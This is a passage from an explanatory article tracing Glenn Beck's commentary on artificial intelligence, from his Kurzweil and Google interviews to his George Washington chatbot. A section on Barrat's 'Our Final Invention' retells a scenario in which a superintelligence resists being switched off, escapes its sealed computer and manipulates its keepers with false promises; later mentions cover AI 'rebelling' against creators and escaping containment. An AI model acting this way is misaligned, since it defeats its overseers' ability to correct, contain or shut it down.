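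The readers then argued about whether they wanted his help. Some feared that donors, academics and officials who despised Beck would come to despise the subject too. Others replied that he could reach millions of people who would never visit LessWrong, and that his critics would ignore the chapter because he gave them much easier targets. One of the worried readers accepted this and withdrew the objection. Another reader claimed that Beck wanted to use the singularity to support intelligent design, the argument that life shows signs of a designer, and had said so in an interview with Kurzweil. The excerpt doesn't make that argument, although the heading of its sidebar about AI, "Intelligent Design?", is a pun on the term.

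### Google, guns and the soul

Kurzweil's second interview, on Beck's television show on November 20, 2012, was more tense. The occasion was his new book, *How to Create a Mind*. TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012) introduced him as a man who expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and people to merge with them by 2045. Danaylov's *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (2012) picked out three of Beck's remarks, mainly to laugh at them.

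In the first, Beck said he used Yahoo even though Google found things Yahoo couldn't. "I am helping you create artificial intelligence if I use Google," he told Kurzweil, adding that he liked technology but didn't trust it in Google's hands. Danaylov found this hilarious, but Beck understood, as many users didn't, that search companies improve their systems by studying what people type and click. Kurzweil joined Google as a director of engineering the following month.

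Beck also asked Kurzweil what separated him from someone who had worked in the eugenics program in the 1930s. Kurzweil wanted to improve human beings, and Beck was asking who would decide what counted as an improvement. Beck ended by saying that he both celebrated and despised Kurzweil, because he didn't know how it would all turn out.

He returned to the subject on January 17, 2013, with an hour on the singularity that also covered 3D printing. The word now had a looser meaning. TheBlaze's *How Are Advancing Tech, the 'Singularity' and Gov't Regulation All Connected?* (2013) first explains it as the point where people and technology become indistinguishable, then reports Beck's version, in which machines start designing things for themselves and surpass humans in intelligence. Either could happen without the other. People could, for example, put computers in their brains without any machine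 becoming smarter than they are.

Beck rejected regulation because he thought technology would change faster than governments could write rules, and he used guns as his example. One guest, Cody Wilson, was trying to make a printable firearm. Wilson said people had downloaded his design for a high-capacity magazine more than 50,000 times in a week while politicians were proposing to ban such magazines. Beck wanted people to govern themselves instead. *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (Press and Appearances, 2013) quotes him as saying that year that there was "nothing to fear as long as we are in control," and that only taking away all technology could stop the trend.

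This argument is reasonable for printed guns, where the danger comes from the person holding one. It works less well for a machine that designs its own successors, which Beck had described on the same program, because self-discipline doesn't help much if the machine no longer depends on its users.

On February 6 he turned to religion. "Technology is fire," he told viewers, good for people who control it but trouble for those it controls. He began with military drones, which he thought the Obama administration was using without public debate about the ethics, and moved on to transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology. According to TheBlaze's *'Transhumanist Movement' Is Coming* (2013), his main question was what the Declaration of Independence's statement that people's rights come from their Creator would mean if people stopped believing in the soul and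 became creators themselves.

His guest was David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale. According to *Expert explains the ethical dangers of using technology to alter human nature* (2013), an article on Beck's site, Gelernter did not object to machines that strengthen the body or lengthen life, but he opposed merging them with the mind because he thought changing how people think would destroy what makes them human. He also said science had become a substitute for religion and researchers no longer asked why they were doing something. Beck agreed, and predicted the ethics of technology would be the biggest issue of the next ten years.

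Neither man gave a clear test for when a change to the mind goes too far, and glasses, literacy and antidepressants all affect how people think. But Beck's question about rights is serious for anyone who believes, as he does, that rights come from God.

### The Google interview

On February 24, 2014, Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Jared Cohen, who ran its policy group Google Ideas, spent an hour on Beck's television show to promote their book *The New Digital Age*. Beck wrote his notes by hand as a precaution, according to TheBlaze's *Glenn Beck Has a Fascinating Talk With the Google Guys* (2014). Beck said the next day that Schmidt had called him the first person they had met in hundreds of interviews who had read the book.

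Beck wanted to discuss whether machines could become people. Schmidt said that consciousness made humans unique and that nobody understood it. Beck asked whether a conscious robot would count as alive. Schmidt wouldn't say, but added that anything of the kind was many years away. Beck replied that Kurzweil, who worked for Schmidt, gave the date as 2030. Schmidt was more pessimistic. *Glenn to Google* (2014) records his complaint that Beck was presenting a highly speculative future as fact.

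Beck and Schmidt were partly talking past each other. Kurzweil had predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, which they could do without being conscious. A machine's abilities determine whether it could do a person's job or escape a person's control. Because Beck asked "what is life?", Schmidt could talk about the mystery of consciousness and say little about what Google's machines might soon be able to do.

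Beck did better on surveillance and power. He asked what would happen if both men were hit by a bus and somebody sinister took over Google. "You are far more powerful than J. Edgar Hoover ever was," he said, referring to the FBI director who kept secret files on politicians. Schmidt replied that Google hadn't done the illegal things Hoover did, and that its governance and culture would prevent it. He said new leaders who tried to change its purpose would face "a huge riot inside the company." These protections were all internal, so Beck had reason to be dissatisfied. When Beck asked what would stop Google from using its data to manipulate people, Schmidt said that the company had no connection inside anyone's brain and wasn't that good, at least not yet, according to Uproxx's *Glenn Beck Interviewed Google’s Eric Schmidt. Hilarity Ensued*.

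Beck also asked whether they believed in the Constitution, particularly the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and both said they did. Schmidt said Google had been upset to learn that the National Security Agency had obtained traffic between its data centers through British intelligence, and that the company had since changed its systems to make this practically impossible.

On the radio the next morning, Beck said he was shocked at how much of his own book Schmidt had denied. Beck called the book "dynamic and terrifying." His colleague Stu Burguiere was more sympathetic. In *Glenn reacts to his interview with Google's top executives* (2014), Burguiere said that people who build technology every day think about it differently from Kurzweil, and that Google had been smart enough to hire Kurzweil anyway.

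### *Our Final Invention*

Loss of control over AI became Beck's main theme in a January 2018 radio segment. He said he was reading two to four books a week, mostly about AI and the future, and that people's apathy worried him. He then read aloud from the first chapter of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, a 2013 book about the dangers of AI. Beck's site published the transcript as *‘Our Final Invention’ Warns That Artificial Intelligence Could End Human Life* (2018).

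Beck first explained three terms to Burguiere. He said AI already existed, as machines that learn and improve. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be able to do everything a human mind can do. Researchers usually define artificial superintelligence as AI far better than people in nearly every field. Beck described it as "a thousand times your brain power" and told listeners to fear it. He said AGI could arrive "any time now" and superintelligence would follow within hours.

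In Barrat's story, an AI rewrites its own program every few minutes and gets 3 percent smarter each time. Two days after passing human level, it is a thousand times smarter than any person. The arithmetic is correct, since a thousandfold gain at 3 percent a time takes about 234 rewrites, which fit into two days if each takes twelve minutes. But this assumes the gains stay at 3 percent. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, the same process could take years or level off.

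Barrat's AI will fail at its goal if somebody switches it off, so it has a motive to escape the sealed computer where its makers keep it, even though it doesn't hate people. He compares it to a human prisoner guarded by mice. The prisoner could promise the mice cheese, long life or protection from the cats, warning that the cats are surely building their own AI. The prisoner would have no particular reason to keep any of these promises.

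Most of the segment is Barrat's writing, but Beck drew his own conclusions. He called for a discussion "on a global scale," which went further than his 2013 advice. Burguiere doubted that an agreement among well-meaning countries would stop Russia. Beck answered that the good guys might share their technology to make sure they got there first. He admitted that this was still dangerous, but said that whoever was first would control it and that a friendly AI could shut down everyone else's work.

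That conclusion fits poorly with the pages he had just read, in which Barrat warns that it isn't clear anyone can control a superintelligence, and that the machine might use this fear of a rival to persuade people to release it. Beck understood that the machine itself was dangerous, but when he turned to what people should do about it, he again thought mostly about who would have it.

His book *The Great Reset* (January 2022), written with Justin Haskins, is about human power too. It attacks the World Economic Forum's program for rebuilding economies after the pandemic. The book's sequel, *Dark Future* (2023), discusses AI at length.

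## AI as a regular subject, and The Torch, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Beck's listeners could try the kind of machine he had been describing since 2008, and he began to talk about AI much more often. In 2023 he was still telling people to rely on self-control and keep the government out of AI. By the end of 2025 he had signed a petition about advanced AI and drafted a constitutional amendment to deny AI legal rights, and he was about to launch his own AI product.

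### ChatGPT, *Dark Future* and Q*

In February 2023 Beck's podcast hosted Jeff Brown, whom it billed as a high-tech expert. Brown predicted that a personalized digital assistant would become the new smartphone (The Glenn Beck Program, *How Long Until We CAN'T Live Without AI?*, 2023).

Beck's own warnings that spring were darker. "We have created Frankenstein," he said in Blaze Media's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (2023). He imagined somebody telling an algorithm to cripple the United States. It would list the steps or, if it had internet access, carry them out. He also worried that an AI might misunderstand its orders and take "protect the planet" to mean killing all humans. But he opposed regulation because he thought it would only give the government more power. He said people should stop worshiping technology and spend more time with each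 other and less online. He had given much the same advice in 2013, and it would not stop somebody from using an algorithm to attack the power grid.

Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, appeared on a Beck television special about fake voices, AI "girlfriends" and elections. He argued that everyone would lose unless all the major players slowed down soon, according to a garbled copy of the program's description on AIPressRoom. Competing companies seem unlikely to all do that without a law or a treaty, and Beck didn't yet want either.

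In 2023, Beck and Justin Haskins published *Dark Future: Uncovering the Great Reset's Terrifying Next Phase* (The Daily Wire, *Glenn Beck's Plan to Create The Next Great American Culture*, 2023). They expect AI and other new technologies to give the institutions they attacked in *The Great Reset* much more control over people's lives. Their next book, *Propaganda Wars* (2024), is about how powerful people influence what the public sees and thinks.

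Beck explained his fear of AI's makers at length in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Researchers at the company had reportedly written to the board about a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") that might be a step toward AGI. Beck wrongly said on air that Altman had delivered the letter. In the transcript published with The Glenn Beck Program's *The MAJOR CRISIS hidden within OpenAI's Sam Altman drama*, he says Q* was probably at an elementary school level in math and could improve very fast. He thought AGI and superintelligence were "around the corner," within about five years. He recalled that Kurzweil had given him dates of 2030 for AGI and 2050 for superintelligence.

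The five years in Beck's forecast end in late 2028. The forecast sounded extreme to many people in 2023. It sounds much less so in December 2026, when AI systems are proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

Most of the segment was about values, though. Beck gave Burguiere the trolley problem, in which a driver can save five people by steering into one. Then he read out an AI's answer to whether one should utter a racial slur if it would save a billion white people. The answer was that this would depend on one's "personal, ethical framework." Beck wondered what would happen if such a system had to distribute scarce food and medicine. He thought it might favor big cities because their populations were more diverse, which he called "maybe not probable, but possible."

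The answer was absurdly evasive, but a chatbot's reluctance to use a slur is weak evidence about how another system would ration medicine. Beck mainly advised listeners to fear the people coding the machine instead of the machine. A few minutes earlier he had said even the scientists didn't know how these systems worked. If that is true, the machine could do things its coders never intended, and listeners had reason to fear the machine too.

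### Kokotajlo, Grok 4 and Tegmark

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who ran the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made roughly that argument on Beck's show in April 2025. In Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025), he said that OpenAI had told him to expect a large effort to control AI that was smarter than people, and that he quit after seeing little or none. He described a company that would build superintelligence anyway, without understanding it. He said many people in the industry knew superintelligence could kill everyone, and that this was part of why some of the companies were founded.

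Around June, Beck again discussed the possibility of humans losing control of AI, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*. He called the recent advances "a quiet detonation" and asked whether the newest ChatGPT model was resisting the people who made it.

On July 9, 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Beck called it possibly one of the last steps to AGI and said this was "the last year that we have before things get really weird." In Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025), he claims that Grok 4 scored 100 percent on any test in any field. The same article contradicts this claim by giving its score on ARC-AGI, a test of progress toward AGI, as 16.2 percent, which was a strong result at the time.

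Beck also repeated Musk's forecasts that Grok 4 would drive breakthroughs in materials within six months and discover new physical laws by 2027. "These are not fantasies," he told listeners. The six months ended in January 2026 without any well-known new material from Grok 4. Beck's own forecast was too vague to be proven wrong, though AI did advance very quickly over the following year.

The record of a House hearing on July 16, 2025 contains a printout of this Blaze Media article. Members of Congress put all kinds of articles into hearing records, so its presence doesn't mean the committee agreed with it.

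Beck's position on regulation changed most visibly in an interview with Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. "So how do you stop it?" Beck asked. Tegmark told him to stop believing that superintelligence was inevitable, and said the companies' lobbyists were spreading that idea. He said human cloning is technically possible too, but it became so stigmatized that it didn't happen. He thought the United States and China could both hold back out of self-interest, because a superintelligence would take power away from whichever country built it. Beck had given a weaker answer in 2018, when Burguiere asked him what would stop Russia.

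Tegmark also compared AI to medicine, which governments regulated more strictly after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. He called exempting AI companies from safety standards corporate welfare, a good argument for a conservative audience. Blaze Media reported that Beck had signed the institute's petition, and he urged his audience to do the same. This was most likely the statement the institute published in October 2025, which would put the interview in the last months of that year. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Only governments could enforce such a ban, though Beck had said two and a half years earlier that regulation would just make governments more powerful.

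### The amendment against AI personhood

Beck drafted a constitutional amendment, the "Prohibition on Artificial Personhood." Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (December 29, 2025) gives the text. The amendment's first clause bars any AI, whatever its abilities, from counting as a person under the Constitution or federal or state law. The second denies AI civil rights, constitutional protections and "standing to sue or be sued." The third lets Congress and the states enforce the ban. The last protects the use of AI in business, science, education and defense, as long as that use gives AI no rights.

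Beck expected AI companies, and the AIs themselves, to campaign for civil rights for AI, because an AI with those rights could vote and nobody could shut it down. But legal personhood comes in degrees. A law professor points out in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* that corporations are legal persons that can own property and make contracts. Yet they can't vote, and courts can dissolve them. A legislature could let an AI own property or make contracts without making it impossible to switch off.

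The second clause could also cause trouble because, if nobody can sue an AI, an injured person has to sue its maker or its user, and the amendment doesn't specify which. The amendment doesn't change corporations' rights, so an AI that ran a company in practice could use them. A superintelligence that had escaped its makers would have little need for legal standing. The amendment is better suited to dealing with people who come to believe that a chatbot is a person and want the law to recognize it as one.

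Some state politicians had similar worries. *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill, introduced in March, that would let voters decide whether the state constitution should deny free-speech rights to AI. The bill's critics said it might also restrict people who use AI to write their own speech. Beck's fourth clause, which protects "lawful purposes", might not settle that question either.

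The December article also contains predictions, including one that AI agents, which can plan a task, open apps, send emails and spend money by themselves, would be a standard technology by Christmas 2026. Blaze Media's staff wrote the article to promote a clip of the show, and it isn't always clear which views are Beck's and which are theirs. Beck had made a stronger prediction that summer in Blaze Media's *Your digital butler is coming*, saying that just about everyone would have an agent in roughly a year. He compared this to the iPhone, which he said everybody had within 18 months, but smartphones took years to reach most people.

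By December 2026 agents can do all these things and many people use them at work, so the later prediction has mostly come true. Adoption has been slower than the earlier one implied. Plenty of people still don't use an agent, and fewer use one with access to their bank account. The prediction in the article's title, that the world would be vastly different and worse in 18 months, runs to the end of June 2027.

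### Jobs, ownership and the singularity

In early 2026, Beck's main concern about AI agents was that people would stop thinking for themselves. On February 2 he discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents posted to each other, sometimes about their own supposed inner lives. According to a summary of The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he said that fluent language did not prove consciousness, and that the real danger was handing over judgment to systems people don't understand. He now separated the question of consciousness from the question of danger, which he had confused when he interviewed Google's Eric Schmidt in 2014. On February 11 *The Glenn Beck Program* featured an AI safety researcher's warning that AI threatened half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

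In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to share the gains from AI. The government would take a half stake in the largest AI companies, with voting shares and board seats, and hold it in a fund for the public. Beck agreed with Sanders that the companies had built their systems on other people's work, but he called the bill Sanders's worst idea, according to Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026). "Do not allow our government to get deeper in bed with these AI companies," he said. He thought the companies were already learning to manipulate people, and that a government with a stake in them would share that power.

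This fits with what he had said about Google for years. In another segment he recalled asking Kurzweil how anyone could invent a competitor to Google if Google's AI could watch the research and finish the idea first. "And so you become a serf," he said, as quoted by Blaze Media. His objection to Sanders is reasonable if the main danger is one institution with too much power, but it doesn't address what should happen to the money or to the people who lose their jobs.

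Later that month he told young people to ignore predictions of doom. "The weight is real, but the despair is a sales pitch," he said in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck to young Americans* (2026). He added that AI could know everything and have "not a single reason to get out of bed." Beck had made a dire prediction himself six months earlier, with "18 months to dystopia." On July 23, *The Glenn Beck Program* returned to "terrifying stories" of AI systems escaping containment.

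At the end of July, Altman said on a podcast that humanity was now "in the singularity" and that it would be wonderful. Beck agreed with the first claim. He compared the singularity to a black hole, where a ship passes a point and can no longer reverse its engines. (In physics, that point is the event horizon, and the singularity is at the center.) "We are there. So now what do we do?" he asked in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026).

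Beck's first answer was to make sure China didn't control the outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the petition. Tegmark had told him that inevitability was a trick and that a race with China would be suicidal. Less than a year later, Beck was telling his audience that there was no way back and that China must not win. His second answer was that towns should bargain hard with companies that wanted to build data centers, and demand an end to property taxes or payment of 20 percent of everyone's electricity. That is practical advice a town can follow whatever happens with superintelligence.

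On the same day, Blaze Media published Beck's attack on Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, for cutting up and shredding millions of books after scanning them. Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck 'outraged'* (2026) connects the shredding with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, but the settlement was over pirated copies, and Anthropic had bought the books it shredded. Beck objected to the idea that a digital copy was enough, not to scanning itself. His objection is understandable, since he has spent two decades collecting old documents.

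By October he was putting the problem in religious terms. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck spots a chilling pattern in AI* (2026), he compared AI to the Tower of Babel and to the Watchers, the angels in the ancient Book of Enoch who teach people forbidden skills. He warned that AI would give everyone abilities "that we have not earned."

### The Torch and George AI

Beck announced The Torch on his radio show on October 27, 2025, and called it the "next and final step in my career." He planned to open his collection of American historical documents to the public through an app and his website on January 5, 2026, under a new private foundation. Deseret News reported that he put the collection at more than a million items and said only the Library of Congress and the National Archives had larger ones. No independent source appears to have confirmed this. The Torch would also hold more than 30 years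 of his own shows, books and speeches. His television show ended that year, but he kept the radio program.

An AI "librarian" called George would answer questions using only George Washington's words, the other founders' writings, the books they would have read and the sermons they would have heard. Beck had often warned that AI could rewrite history, and he wanted a record that nobody could alter. He said he had registered the documents on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to change. This can show whether a file has been altered since registration, but not whether the original was genuine or what the collectors left out.

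Beck included thousands of sermons in the library because he believes that "almost everything in the Declaration and Bill of Rights came from the pulpits," as quoted in The New Republic's *The Reason Why Glenn Beck Made a Weird AI George Washington*. Many historians would give more weight to English law and Enlightenment philosophy. According to a summary of *The Glenn Beck Program*, Beck built the library with David Barton, a Christian activist and writer on the founders. Barton's publisher withdrew his book about Thomas Jefferson in 2012 because of factual errors.

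#### The preview

Beck posted a preview of George in early December, probably on Saturday the 6th. It showed him at a table with a podcast microphone and a muscular digital Washington in a black T-shirt. Beck asked what America's biggest problem was. When George started to answer in a formal style, Beck told it to "dumb it down." George then said it had 29 points with references, and Beck interrupted again to ask for today's language. George answered that the problem was "all moral" and that Americans had lost the virtues on which freedom depends.

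Reviewers found this very funny. The New Republic quoted the monitoring group Right Wing Watch, which said George sounded exactly like Glenn Beck. The magazine also compared the project to Musk's promotion of Grok as a corrective to biased AI. Gizmodo's *Glenn Beck Is Giving American History the Grokipedia Treatment* predicted that the longer interview would also be Beck's opinions "dressed up in an animated George Washington." The critics had seen only a few minutes of an unreleased product, and they already disliked Beck. Beck gave his side on December 9, in a segment of The Glenn Beck Program's *What Glenn's Haters Got Wrong About 'George AI'* (2025).

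#### The claim about hallucination

Beck said George would answer "without hallucination" because everything was on "a secure, isolated server, where every document is memorized verbatim." He also said an "electric fence" kept other information out.

Isolation removes one source of error, since a system with no internet connection can't repeat a false claim it has just found on a website. But language models hallucinate mostly because of how they write. A model builds its answer piece by piece from words that are likely to come next, and nothing in that process checks the finished sentence against a document. Developers can make errors rarer by having the system search an archive first and give the model the relevant passages. Even if the archive holds a perfect copy of every letter, the model can still misread a passage or credit Washington with an opinion that was Jefferson's.

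George probably also draws on more than eighteenth-century letters and sermons. It speaks fluent modern English, which it could hardly have learned from those sources, so the underlying model almost certainly learned from modern text too. According to The Daily Beast's *MAGA Mouthpiece Bizarrely Interviews AI Founding Father*, Beck introduced the conversation by saying, "We fed in all of the conditions of what's happening in America today," so somebody had to decide what those conditions were.

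In Mediaite's *Glenn Beck Posts Utterly Bizarre Sit-Down Interview With George Washington AI Bot*, George begins by saying that the greatest danger to the republic "lies not in foreign arms or political faction." But Washington's Farewell Address of 1796 warns about faction at length and calls the spirit of party the "worst enemy" of popular governments. George got Washington's priorities wrong, though its later remarks about virtue and reckless borrowing have a real basis, because the address also calls religion and morality indispensable and advises against piling up debt. Readers could catch such mistakes if George showed its 29 references next to each answer, but people who think it can't make mistakes are less likely to check them.

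#### After the launch

The Torch opened in January 2026 with plans to add features over twelve months. Beck had warned in the preview that, because computing power was so expensive, he would at first interview George himself, using questions sent in by the audience. He hoped the cost would come down as more people bought memberships.

He soon used George on the air. In an episode of *The Glenn Beck Program* from early 2026, he described how it would teach a 13-year-old about school walkouts against immigration enforcement. Jefferson and Madison attacked a 1798 law that let the president deport foreigners, but George still had to apply old texts to a new dispute, and its answer would depend heavily on which texts it used. Beck has also used a second system, "Glenn AI," which draws on his own past words. It wrote a monologue for his February 2 show. This system is less objectionable because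 Beck is alive and can correct it when it misrepresents him.

### The radio show in 2026

Radio remains Beck's largest platform. Deseret News put his audience at around 8.75 million in October 2025, the fourth largest in American radio, without saying who had counted it. The estimate in 2008 was 6.5 million. AI is now a regular subject on his radio show, but politics still takes up much of it. On October 8, 2026, four days after the article about Babel, *The Glenn Beck Program* warned listeners about the Democratic Socialists of America and the Senate race in Michigan.
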